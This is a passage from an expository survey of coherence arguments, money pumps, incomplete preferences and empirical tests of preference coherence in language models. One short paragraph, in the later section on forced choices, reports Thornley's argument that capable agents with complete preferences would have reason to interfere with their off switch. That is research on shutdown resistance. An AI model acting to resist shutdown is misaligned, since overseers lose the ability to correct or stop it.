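The last row is worse for her than the first only if she would rather have 100p than 97p, and none of her swaps shows that she would. The observer has ascribed this preference to her on other grounds. He has also assumed that C is worth the same to her at the end as at the start, and that she doesn't enjoy swapping. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to travel to Paris and then pays to come home. The airline hasn't pumped the traveller for money, because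 she wanted to visit Paris and then come back.

Even if he is right, it is hard to say what she did wrong. If a dominated strategy is one that leads to something worse, by her own preferences, than she could have had, then everything she could do is dominated. Stopping at any of the first three rows is worse than stopping at the next one, and stopping at the fourth is worse than stopping at the first. Thornley's definition avoids this by considering each respect separately. Ending up with C and 97p is worse than the start in money and no better in any other respect, whereas B and 99p is better in one respect and worse in another. But to apply this definition, the observer has to know which respects she cares about, and he can't infer that from her choices between A, B and C.

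*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* warns that this simple form of the argument is seriously flawed. One problem is that a woman who knows the trader's plan can avoid the loss. Suppose the offers stop as soon as she refuses one. She knows that if she holds A, she will swap it for C. So when she holds B, she is in effect choosing between B and C, and she keeps B. She has paid one penny for something she prefers to what she had.

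A cleverer trader can still exploit her. This time she starts with A, and he tells her in advance about three offers, of which she can accept at most one. First, she can pay a penny to keep A and end the bargaining. If she declines, he will offer her B in exchange for A. If she declines that too, he will offer her C for A.

She works backwards from the last offer, which she would accept because she prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B now and C later, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A less a penny now and B later, so she pays the penny. She could have kept A for nothing by declining all three offers.

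Philosophers call this kind of reasoning backward induction. It usually assumes that she would stay rational, and keep trusting herself to be rational, even after making an irrational choice. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* weakens this assumption by using a pump in which the recommended move always ends the bargaining, as it does here. The argument then needs to assume only that she is rational at the points she could reach by rational choices.

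The pump also relies on decision-tree separability, the assumption that what it is rational to do now doesn't depend on what one chose earlier. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* discusses this assumption. If the woman could decide at the outset to decline every offer and stick to it, she would keep both A and her penny. But at the last offer she would have to turn down C, which she prefers to A.

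Money pumps of this kind also do not establish all of transitivity. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic pump works only on cycles of strict preference. Someone who prefers Rome with a dollar to Rome alone, but is indifferent between Paris and either of them, violates transitivity without such a cycle. She might swap Rome with the dollar for Paris and then Paris for Rome, but she has no reason to. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends all four of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but he assumes completeness in arguing for the other three, and he has only something close to a money pump for continuity.

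### Advice, interpretation and prediction

Gustafsson uses the axioms normatively. He asks whether an otherwise rational person who violated one of them would, in some possible situation, pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew what she was facing. For someone who already has preferences, this is advice to satisfy the axioms, and it may be good advice even if she never faces such a situation. It doesn't imply that she or a machine would follow it.

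Using the axioms to interpret agents' choices makes the second premise of the coherence argument trivial. Suppose an interpreter assumes that every agent is coherent. He sees a woman trade her way from C and 100p to C and 97p, and concludes that she enjoys swapping or wanted to get rid of some coins. He may be right. But if he always accepts some explanation of this kind, he will never observe anyone pursuing a dominated strategy, and every agent, however stupid, will count as avoiding them.

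To use the theorems descriptively, we have to identify preferences or losses in some other way. Thornley imagines an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. We can't determine from the theorems whether it cares about flavours or sequences of trades. If it cares about flavours, we should expect a capable agent to notice the problem and stop, but if it cares about sequences of trades, it is getting what it wants and may well carry on.

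Money and energy are useful here because we can measure them without knowing what the agent prefers. Suppose a firm runs a program that trades fuel contracts, and the firm loses money whenever the program's trades bring it back to the holdings it started with. We might predict that programs that stay in use for a year rarely do this, and we could test that prediction against the firm's accounts. Likewise, a biologist could measure how much energy a bird wastes by flying between three feeding places and ending up where it started.

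But an agent may not care about what the observer measures. A man who gives half his income to his daughter loses money every month, but he isn't pursuing a dominated strategy if he would rather she had it. An observer who sees agents stop losing money can conclude that their preferences have become more coherent only if he has reason to think they wanted the money.

### A utility function for everything

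Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, used a construction that others had noticed before him to show how little it means to say that an agent maximizes utility. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in every situation. In a world without chance, a policy produces a single complete history from any given starting point, including everything the agent does. Call this history h*, and let

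u(h) = 1 if h = h*, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

The policy achieves a utility of 1, the maximum possible, so the agent maximizes utility. The same is true of a robot that lies on the floor twitching, a system that always takes the option labelled A, and the woman who lost three pence, since this function assigns 1 to her swaps and 0 to keeping her money. If chance plays a part, we can assign 1 to every history in which the agent follows its policy throughout, and 0 to all others.

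Scoring whole histories matters here. Suppose the robot instead got one point for each step at which it followed its policy, which was to twitch ten times and then fall apart. Following the policy would score 10. If holding still on the tenth step would let the robot survive and twitch 90 more times, disobeying the policy that once would score 99, so the policy would not be optimal.

This is the extreme form of redescription, in which no two courses of action share an outcome, so no choices can conflict. Shah concludes that an agent can maximize expected utility without being goal-directed in the ordinary sense, and that arguments about the dangers of goal-directed systems therefore need another premise. He thinks people may well build AI systems with goals, but that is a claim about what people will build, and they could build something else.

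In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. A common reply is to restrict the utility functions. For example, we could require that utility depend only on what the woman holds at the end of the day and rise with money. Then she can't be maximizing utility if she ends up with C and 97p, because she could have had C and 100p.

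We could also require the utility function to be simple. Suppose a robot presses one of two buttons at each of 20 steps, which gives 2²⁰ possible sequences. An observer considers only utility functions that take ten binary digits to write in some code, and each has a single best sequence. There are 2¹⁰ such functions, so a robot that presses buttons at random has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of maximizing one of them. The hypothesis that the robot maximizes a function this simple is therefore easy to refute. Shah's function for a random sequence generally needs about 20 digits, as many as the sequence itself.

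The observer has to choose the code before he sees what the robot does. Otherwise, he could give its actual history a very short name. He also has to exclude functions on which many histories tie for best, because the simplest function gives every history the same utility, and every robot maximizes it.

### When only the final state matters

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, model an agent whose utility depends only on the state of the world at some final time. The agent can see the whole state at each step, and its action fully determines the next state. The paper identifies the policies that can be optimal only if every final state is equally good, in which case the agent's actions make no difference.

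Suppose a robot can move from any room in a building to any other at each step, and its policy is to stay where it is. If it starts in room A, it ends up in room A, so room A must be at least as good as every other room. If it starts in room B, room B must be at least as good as every other room. The same is true of all the rooms, so they must be equally good. The general proof is similar:

1. Choose a value v(f) for each final state f. Then work backwards. The value V of a state at an earlier time is the highest value among the states that the agent can move to next.
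2. A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to one of the states with the highest value.
3. Suppose the agent could move to X or Y from either of two states. It moves to X from one and to Y from the other, at the same time step. If its policy is optimal, the first move requires V(X) ≥ V(Y) and the second requires V(Y) ≥ V(X), so V(X) = V(Y).
4. Suppose the policy leads from X to the final state x and from Y to the final state y. An optimal policy achieves the full value of each state, so v(x) = V(X) = V(Y) = v(y).
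5. If equalities of this kind link all the final states, every final state has the same value. If they don't, we can group the final states that are linked, rank the groups by the agent's choices between them, and use the ranks as values. The policy is optimal for these values, which are not all equal.

The theorem's important assumption is that only the final state has value. The theorem can't show that the robot cares which room it ends up in. A robot that values every minute of sitting still does very well by staying put. Wentworth and Lorell say that every policy is optimal for some non-trivial values if we can freely choose the rewards at earlier steps. One reader objected in the comments that the theorem assumes most of what coherence theorems are meant to prove, since they usually start with preferences and derive a utility function.

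The objection is right if the theorem is meant to show that agents have preferences over final states. It is less damaging if we treat the theorem as a test, like GARP, of whether a policy could belong to an agent that has such preferences and no others. A policy can fail this test, though it rarely will. Suppose there are three rooms, the robot makes only one move, and we choose its policy at random from those that assign one destination to each starting room. Of the 27 possible policies, only the six that assign a different destination to each starting room will fail. With ten rooms, a random policy will fail only about one time in 2,756. Under any other policy, there is a room where the robot never ends up, and the policy is optimal if that room is bad and all the others are equally good. If we allowed no ties between rooms, only three of the 27 policies would pass.

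The test also requires that the robot could have reached the same final state by more than one path. In an example from the comments, someone who enters by the front door goes to prize room A, and someone who enters by the side door goes to prize room B. This behavior is inconsistent if both rooms can be reached from either door. But if the description of the final state includes which door the person used, no two paths lead to the same state and every policy passes.

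Wentworth and Lorell use the theorem to argue that a system with a large effect on things in the distant future must behave roughly as if it were maximizing a utility function over those things. The theorem supports a claim of this kind about systems whose aims are all in the distant future, and it doesn't require a trader who sets out to exploit them. But it involves no uncertainty, so it doesn't yield the probabilities that expected utility theory needs. Their proof also fails if the agent can't see the whole state of the world.

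### A, A-minus and B

Thornley's main objection is that no theorem states what the first premise of the coherence argument claims. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief.

The closest result is the complete class theorem, which concerns policies for choosing actions based on observations. According to the theorem, a policy maximizes expected utility, for some assignment of nonzero probabilities to all possible circumstances, if and only if no other policy dominates it by doing better in some circumstances and worse in none. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

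Some critics replied that these all count as coherence theorems, and that Thornley had defined the term too narrowly. Even under a broader definition, the coherence argument still needs a reason to expect that an agent's preferences will be complete.

Suppose an agent prefers A to A-minus, a slightly worse version of A, but has no view on how B compares with either, like the person choosing between Paris and Rome. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (Mandler, 2025) explains how such gaps can arise. A person may think several utility functions are reasonable and reach no overall judgement about two options when those functions disagree.

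The agent can take A, or give it up for a choice between A-minus and B. Since it doesn't prefer A to B, it might give up A. Since it doesn't prefer B to A-minus, it might then take A-minus, which is worse than the A it could have had. But its preferences don't force it to do this, whereas the woman paid her penny because of her cyclic preferences.

Thornley proposes a rule that such agents never choose an option worse, by their own preferences, than one they have already turned down. An agent that has given up A will therefore take B rather than A-minus. This violates none of its preferences, since it doesn't prefer A-minus to B.

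The rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what choices are coming, and it plans ahead. Suppose it has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z, and the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. This conflicts with the agent's preferences only if it prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it also prefers X to Z, so both remaining options are worse than X, and an agent that had planned ahead would have taken X. Because the proof relies on transitivity, it doesn't cover an agent with cyclic preferences.

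### Contracts between parts of an agent

In *Why Not Subagents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that agents with incomplete preferences still have a reason to complete them. Wentworth had once held that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated strategies. He and Lorell compare such an agent to two people, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one of them will veto any swap between anchovy and either of the others.

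Suppose John and David have mushroom pizza on 50 evenings and are offered anchovy instead, and on another 50 they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. If John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, they eat 50 mushroom pizzas and 50 anchovy. If both give up their vetoes, they eat 50 anchovy pizzas and 50 pepperoni, which is better for both.

If the offers are less evenly balanced, they can leave part of the contract to chance. Suppose they get the anchovy offer on only 20 of the 50 mushroom evenings. If David gave up his veto for certain, anchovy would fall from 50 evenings to 20, and he might not sign. But if he gives it up with a probability of 40 percent, they can expect 30 mushroom pizzas, 50 anchovy and 20 pepperoni, so the only change is that pepperoni replaces mushroom on 20 evenings.

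Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them by committing itself in advance. They also point out several weaknesses in their argument. In their example, John and David must share the same beliefs about which offers they will get, and they think about the future when they sign the contract but not when they decide on swaps.

Thornley replied that the loss comes from the vetoes. An agent that has no preference between mushroom and anchovy is free to accept the anchovy, and it can plan to swap it for pepperoni later without needing a contract. This seems right, but Wentworth and Lorell could say that an agent which always makes these swaps is behaving as if it preferred pepperoni to anchovy and anchovy to mushroom, so it has in effect completed its preferences.

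Other critics make a similar point about Thornley's rule. After giving up A for B, the agent will never go from B to A-minus, just as if it preferred B. Thornley accepts that an agent following the rule may eventually behave as though its preferences were complete. But first, for every pair of options between which it has a gap, it must have turned down something it prefers to one of them. That could take a very long time or never happen.

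Another objection is that real agents don't know in advance what they will be offered. Thornley answers that we can then blame any loss on their ignorance rather than their preferences. This is a good answer to someone who thinks rationality requires completeness. It is less helpful against a prediction about which agents will do well, since losses from ignorance still count. But the critic would have to show that ignorant agents lose more if their preferences have gaps. In Thornley's example they need not, because the agent only has to remember that it gave up A to avoid ending up with A-minus.

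### Why forced choices cannot settle the dispute

If this agent has to choose, it may take B over A, A-minus over B, and A over A-minus. An observer who defines preferences by choices will call this a cycle of preferences. A second observer, who allows for gaps in preferences, will agree about what the agent chose but say that its only preference is for A over A-minus.

Thornley's rule makes no difference to this disagreement. An agent that follows it takes B over A-minus if it has already turned down A, and otherwise might take either. The first observer can say that the agent's preferences changed when it turned down A, or that A-minus is a different option once A has gone. He will never find a gap in its preferences, because the agent always takes something. Wentworth and Lorell say that coherence is about revealed preferences, which a system usually has regardless of any other kinds of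 preference it may have. Thornley uses "preference" to mean an attitude that an agent can lack even when it chooses. We can't settle which of these to call a preference by observing more choices between pairs.

An observer can get better evidence by letting the agent decline to choose, or by adding a dollar to A. If the dollar doesn't change how often the agent takes A over B, a gap in its preferences explains this better than indifference does, though someone who believes the agent's preferences are complete could still attribute the result to error.

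Thornley is interested in preferential gaps because he hopes to use them to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown. He argues that useful agents with complete preferences will often care whether anyone presses their off switch, which gives them a reason to interfere with it. Developers don't need to settle what a preference is to test whether a system would accept a small loss in order to influence the switch.

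### Pressure towards coherence

Grace agrees that any behaviour is compatible with maximizing some utility function, but she argues that coherence can still make some behaviour more likely. An agent that notices it is working against itself has a reason to change. Its designers, or a process that selects for success, may also make it more coherent, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

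Her argument depends on an agent's internal preferences, rather than those an observer could ascribe to it. In one of her examples, an assistant program offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to pay $7 for one that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership that no longer lets its user attend the classes. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it really has separate preferences for a gym membership, for a better membership and for saving money, and weighs them inconsistently from one deal to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

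Grace defends the idea of internal preferences by comparing two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy sitting there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but we would expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off. This prediction relies on evidence about what the couples want, and it could turn out to be false, so the explanation isn't circular. To apply the same idea to a machine, we would need comparable evidence of what is going on inside it.

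Grace also suspects that pressure towards coherence makes agents more goal-directed, because agents that work against themselves waste effort. Suppose an agent is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones. She thinks it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop a desire for some elaborate sequence of purchases. This is plausible if the agent started out wanting balls, but as she says, we don't know how strong the pressure is. People still make incoherent choices in Allais's problem after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also does not conclude that a coherent agent must be goal-directed.

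The strength of the pressure depends partly on how often incoherence loses the agent money. If an agent loses three pence each time it goes round a cycle, but gets the chance only once in 10,000 decisions, it loses an average of 0.0003 pence per decision. Looking for cycles in its preferences is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

It is also uncertain how this pressure would change an agent's preferences. Losses give an agent a reason to eliminate cycles in its strict preferences, but no reason to fill gaps in its preferences if it can avoid losses by following Thornley's rule. They also don't determine what its coherent preferences will be about. Developers often reward AI systems for how a task turns out, and a system that keeps cycling through the same choices will complete fewer tasks, so there is good reason to expect training to discourage cycling. But this depends on which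 outcomes developers reward, which a coherence theorem doesn't establish.

A researcher could test Grace's claim by training copies of a learning program in two markets that differ only in whether going round in a circle costs money. Showing that cycles become rarer with experience wouldn't be enough, because Davidson and Carlsmith's subjects became almost perfectly consistent even though their inconsistency cost them nothing. The researcher would decide beforehand which options count as the same, and ask each question twice, as Birnbaum does, to tell whether cyclic preferences or just mistakes had become rarer. If losses create pressure towards coherence, cyclic preferences should become rarer in the market where they cost money than in the other.

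He could test for completeness in the same experiment by looking for pairs of options where slightly improving one doesn't change what the programs choose. If the cycles disappear from the expensive market but these pairs are as common as before, the programs have learned to avoid losses without completing their preferences.

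## Inferring and testing preferences in machine learning

Testing whether a program has become more coherent requires a way to find out what it wants. Machine learning researchers had already tried to write programs that find out what people want. Their usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much she wants it. The method generally assumes that she acts optimally, or does so apart from random errors.

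Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a program could infer if it didn't know how rational she was. They split the explanation of her behaviour into two parts. The reward function R describes what she wants. The planner p turns what she wants into what she does, and includes all her skills, biases and mistakes. Together they produce her policy π, the rule that determines what she does in every situation:

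p(R) = π.

The program sees only π. Suppose a woman always takes tea over coffee. At least three pairs of planner and reward explain this:

| Her planner | Her reward |
|---|---|
| Always gets her what she wants most | She wants tea |
| Always gets her what she wants least | She wants coffee |
| Takes tea whatever she wants | She wants nothing |

Observing her for longer doesn't show which explanation is right. If she walks past a coffee shop to reach a tea room, she may be very good at getting tea or very bad at getting coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the program already has a full description of what she would do in every possible situation, and all three explanations still fit that description.

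Every reward function fits, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward. A program that acts on its guess about what she wants can therefore go badly wrong. Whatever it does, there is a reward function that fits her behaviour and under which the program falls short of the best it could have done by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

This doesn't undermine tests such as GARP, which assume that a shopper's planner picks the best basket she can afford and that she cares only about what is in it. If her purchases fail the test, an economist may conclude that her planner is faulty, but he then needs a further assumption about the fault to say what she wanted.

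### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

When several theories fit the data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them, and argue as follows:

1. Given any pair that fits, a few more lines of code can apply the planner to the reward and produce π. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself.
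2. Given π, a few more lines can produce a planner that follows π regardless and a reward of zero for everything. They can also produce a reward of 1 for whatever π does, with a planner that simply takes the action with the highest reward.
3. So these empty explanations are always close to the simplest possible.

The reward of 1 for whatever she does is the same as Shah's utility function. The perverse explanation is also simple. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes very little code, so an explanation that gives her the exact opposite of her real wants is about as simple as the one that gets them right.

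Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they don't prove, that the explanation we would endorse is much more complex than the empty ones, because it has to distinguish a person's tastes from her biases. For example, thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, affects how much people will pay for things. A full explanation would have to include how large this effect is for her, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions. So the explanation contains information that her behaviour alone doesn't supply.

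The unproved step matters because simplicity might still select the explanation we would endorse if that explanation were the simplest. The proof limits how much longer the empty explanations can be than the simplest one, but that limit could well be 20 binary digits. If each extra digit of code halves an explanation's probability, a gap of 20 digits favours the shorter one by about a million to one. The lengths also depend on the computer language. One could contrive a language in which the right explanation was very short, but designing it would require already knowing which explanation was right.

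To choose between explanations of a person's behaviour, a program needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions.

Looking inside an agent can help us infer its preferences. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think from his confidence that he has a better hand. If we could read the procedure she followed, we could see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when she was likely to win or likely to lose. But we would have to know which parts of the procedure represented the cards and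 which represented Bob, and this is hard to discover in a human brain.

Researchers who want programs to learn people's biases have tried several assumptions. In 2015, Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. Cundy and Filan (2018) added biases that come from dividing a plan into smaller plans. A 2019 conference submission, *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, learned the planner instead of starting from a list of biases, either by assuming that the planner was close to rational or by training on examples of how planners behave.

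Such assumptions can exclude the woman who wants coffee and always fails to get it, since she is very far from rational. Researchers can also partly test these assumptions. If a program has learned how people pursue known goals, researchers can check its predictions on other tasks with known goals. Using it to infer unknown goals, however, requires assuming that people plan the same way in those tasks.

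### What a fitted utility can hide

Even if we assume that people choose by utility apart from random errors, the fitted utilities don't reveal whether the assumption is true. A common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option one utility and sets

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))).

Options with equal utility each win half the time, and an option whose utility is higher by 1 wins 73 percent of the time.

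Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60 percent of the time. She chooses each option 60 percent of the time against one alternative and 40 percent against the other, so the best fit gives all three the same utility. She therefore appears indifferent, just as she would if she had tossed a coin each time. No set of utilities can represent the cycle, so the fitted model doesn't show it.

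To find it, a researcher has to test how well the model fits. He can compare it with one that estimates a separate probability for each pair. For n choices, divided equally between the pairs and coming out at exactly 60 percent, the likelihood-ratio statistic is

2n(0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8) ≈ 0.0403n.

There are three probabilities but only two utility differences to estimate, which leaves one degree of freedom. The usual 5 percent threshold for the test statistic is then 3.84, and reaching it takes about 96 choices, or 32 for each pair. Because observed proportions vary from sample to sample, a study of that size would miss the cycle about half the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting it would require about 195 choices.

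Detecting it would show that one fixed utility for each option doesn't explain the choices, but not that her preferences are cyclic. The three probabilities add up to only 1.8, which a mixture of transitive rankings can produce.

A model can also predict choices with high accuracy when those choices contain cycles. Suppose 99 options are divided into 33 groups of three. Someone always chooses from the better group when two options come from different groups, but her choices within each group form a cycle, so every option belongs to a cycle. Of the 4,851 possible pairs, 4,752 are between groups. A model that has learned the order of the groups will predict about 98 percent of her choices, even if it is wrong about every pair within a group.

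### Gambles and axioms

A language model is a program that generates text. Researchers can ask a model to choose between options as they would ask a person, and can ask each question in a new session so that the model has no record of its earlier answers.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five sets of five gambles, including Tversky's. They worded each question in six ways, for instance giving the chance of winning as a fraction or a percentage. They presented each pair of gambles in both orders and repeated everything with ten random seeds, for 60,000 choices in all.

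For each model, wording and set of gambles, they tested weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture of transitive rankings, each against an unconstrained alternative that allows cycles. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors gave substantial evidence against transitivity, all from versions that Meta had trained further to hold conversations or follow instructions.

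The test allowed for cycles, so its result isn't circular. But Song and colleagues combined the answers from both orders of each pair before testing. A model that always picks the first gamble would therefore choose each gamble half the time, and would pass both tests while ignoring the gambles themselves. Song and colleagues found that small changes in presentation could greatly alter the answers, so it matters how often the models chose the same gamble when the order changed. They also restricted each answer to a single token, a word or part of a word, so the models couldn't decline to choose or reason beforehand.

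Reasoning seems to help models satisfy the axioms of rationality. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and scored each model by the share of its decisions that satisfied these axioms. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering scored consistently higher than those that did not.

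Tak and colleagues then estimated utilities only for reasoning models, mainly the small model Qwen3-4B, because the others so often failed the axioms. This is a sensible order in which to proceed, but passing the axioms doesn't make the estimates unique. Tak and colleagues describe the value of a sum x as x^ρ and the weight of a probability p as

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α).

If a chance p of winning G is exactly as good as a sure sum S, these formulas imply

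S/G = exp(−(β/ρ)(−ln p)^α).

So the sure sums determine α and the ratio of β to ρ, but not β and ρ separately. For example, suppose one agent values money in proportion to the amount and weights probabilities accurately, while another takes the square root of both the amount and the probability. Both find a 25 percent chance of $100 exactly as good as $25, and they agree about every other gamble with a single prize. Mosteller and Nogee faced the same problem. In their first analysis, Tak and colleagues fix ρ at 1 and assume that probabilities are weighted accurately. To separate value from weight, a researcher needs further evidence, such as answers about gambles with two prizes.

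Sometimes perfectly consistent choices don't determine an estimate, as with the people who refused every trade in the health surveys. The same thing happened when Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3 to act out fear, and it rejected every gamble that mixed a gain with a loss. Its rate of exchange between gains and losses could have been anything above the highest ratio they had offered, so they plotted a line just above that ratio as a stand-in.

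### Values over many kinds of outcome

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues looked for preferences over a much wider range of options, using 510 outcomes in 30 categories. They had models choose between two outcomes at a time, such as a 10 percent fall in global poverty and the gift of a horse, and tested whether each model's choices fit a single utility function. They concluded that language models form more coherent values as they become more capable, including values that nobody deliberately programmed.

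Because the models had to choose, these experiments could test transitivity but not completeness. A utility function can fit the choices well overall even when they contain many intransitive cycles, as with the 99 options. It may also fit only the outcomes on the list.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend to new outcomes. For some of the original outcomes, they wrote three weaker and three stronger versions, making a ladder of seven steps. They asked models to compare each step with 30 other statements, repeating each question ten times in each order. If a model's preferences are coherent, it should choose the outcome at least as often after an improvement as before.

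Ajayi and colleagues first used another model, GPT-5.5, to check that each ladder ran from worse to better, and kept 100 of the 146 ladders. This selection doesn't make the test circular, because they discarded ladders before testing and based their choices on a different model's answers. They then tested 16 model configurations, some with reasoning on and some with it off.

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the higher one about 97 percent of the time. But when they compared the steps with other statements, an average of only 59.5 percent of the seven-step curves never fell. In the rest, the model picked at least one higher step less often than a lower one when each was compared with the same statement. The average includes a GLM-4.5 model that had not been trained to follow instructions, which scored 10.1 percent. The highest score was 80.1 percent,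 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a simple model to 80 percent of the pairings and used it to predict the rest. In this model, every step up a given ladder changes the log-odds of choosing the outcome by the same amount. Its predictions scored an average of 91.8 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, compared with 66.4 when the researchers shuffled the steps. So the same choices look coherent when judged by these predictions but incoherent when judged by the curves. The tested models respond to improvements in general, but the curves show how often they fail to do so in particular cases.

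A model can fail the curve test by chance. Suppose its true chance of choosing the outcome rises steadily from 20 percent at the lowest step to 80 percent at the highest. If its 20 answers at each step varied independently, its observed curve would fall somewhere more often than not. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this problem by making the models' answers less random, with the temperature set to zero. They report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1, so chance probably explains only some of the failures.

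In another way the test is lenient. A curve that stays flat never falls, so a model that always rejects the outcome, however much it improves, will pass. To see whether choices responded to the ladder at all, Ajayi and colleagues counted how many curves had a statistically reliable trend. The results for some of the models were:

| Model | Never fell, reasoning off | Never fell, reasoning on | Had a trend, reasoning off | Had a trend, reasoning on |
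|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more coherent. In four of these five models, fewer curves fell when reasoning was on, but in all five, fewer curves had a trend. Some of the improvement may therefore come from curves that became flat. A flat curve can be coherent, since someone may care far more about one outcome than about any improvement in another, but it is weak evidence of coherence.

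The results also count against the claim that coherence grows with capability. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. This is only one model family, though, and companies often train small models to imitate larger ones, so size may not be the only difference.

### Beliefs and costs in medical decisions

All these experiments asked models what they would choose among stated options. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients and asked for a diagnosis. A model could answer that the patient had the condition or that she didn't, or it could defer. The researchers wanted to infer how bad the model considered a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral.

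Here too, one decision can fit different combinations of beliefs and costs. Suppose a model must say whether someone is ill, without the option to defer, and it says yes. If it gives illness a 30 percent chance, saying yes minimizes expected cost only if a missed illness is at least 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as a false alarm. If it gives illness a 50 percent chance, a missed illness need only be at least as bad as a false alarm. So Yamin and colleagues asked each model separately for the probability of illness and treated its answer as its belief. They then found the costs that best explained its decisions, assuming that it minimized expected cost apart from random errors.

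The researchers tested GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in infants. The fitted costs matched 61 to 82 percent of each model's decisions. The costs that the models stated when asked matched only 24 to 58 percent.

The researchers scored the fitted costs on the same decisions they used to fit them, so the score measures how well the costs describe those decisions and doesn't test them on new ones. They estimated only two cost ratios from many patients, which leaves little room for overfitting. A bigger concern is that some models almost always deferred. If a model deferred on every patient, a deferral cost of zero would explain all its decisions, and the score would be 100 percent even if the model deferred without weighing anything. It would help to compare each score with that of a rule that always gives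 the model's most common answer.

The researchers also tested the fitted costs on new decisions by prompting the models to use specified costs. They predicted how much the decisions would improve, measured by the specified costs, if the models adopted those costs and kept the same beliefs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers used costs estimated from the decisions the models made after the prompt. However, this second result checks the description rather than testing a prediction, because it uses the outcomes it is supposed to explain.

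Separating beliefs from costs worked less well when they changed the beliefs. They told the models the true probability of illness and predicted how much each model would improve, assuming that its costs stayed the same. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26, so the models predicted to improve most tended to improve slightly less. Telling the models the probability also changed the costs that best explained their decisions.

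Even repeating a model's own earlier probability estimate in the prompt had this effect. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, it raised the share of decisions that the fitted costs explained from 74.6 to 100 percent. If the model had already been acting on its estimate, repeating it should have changed nothing. Either the probability it stated was not the belief behind its decisions, or seeing the number changed how it decided. Yamin and colleagues checked that small random errors in the stated probabilities made little difference to the estimated costs, but such errors would not produce this pattern.

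### Training for coherence

The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using representation theorems both to test models for coherence and to train them for it. A developer would generate choice problems, collect the model's answers, and calculate a penalty for violating the axioms. The developer does not need to supply correct answers, because the penalty depends only on whether the model's answers are consistent with each other.

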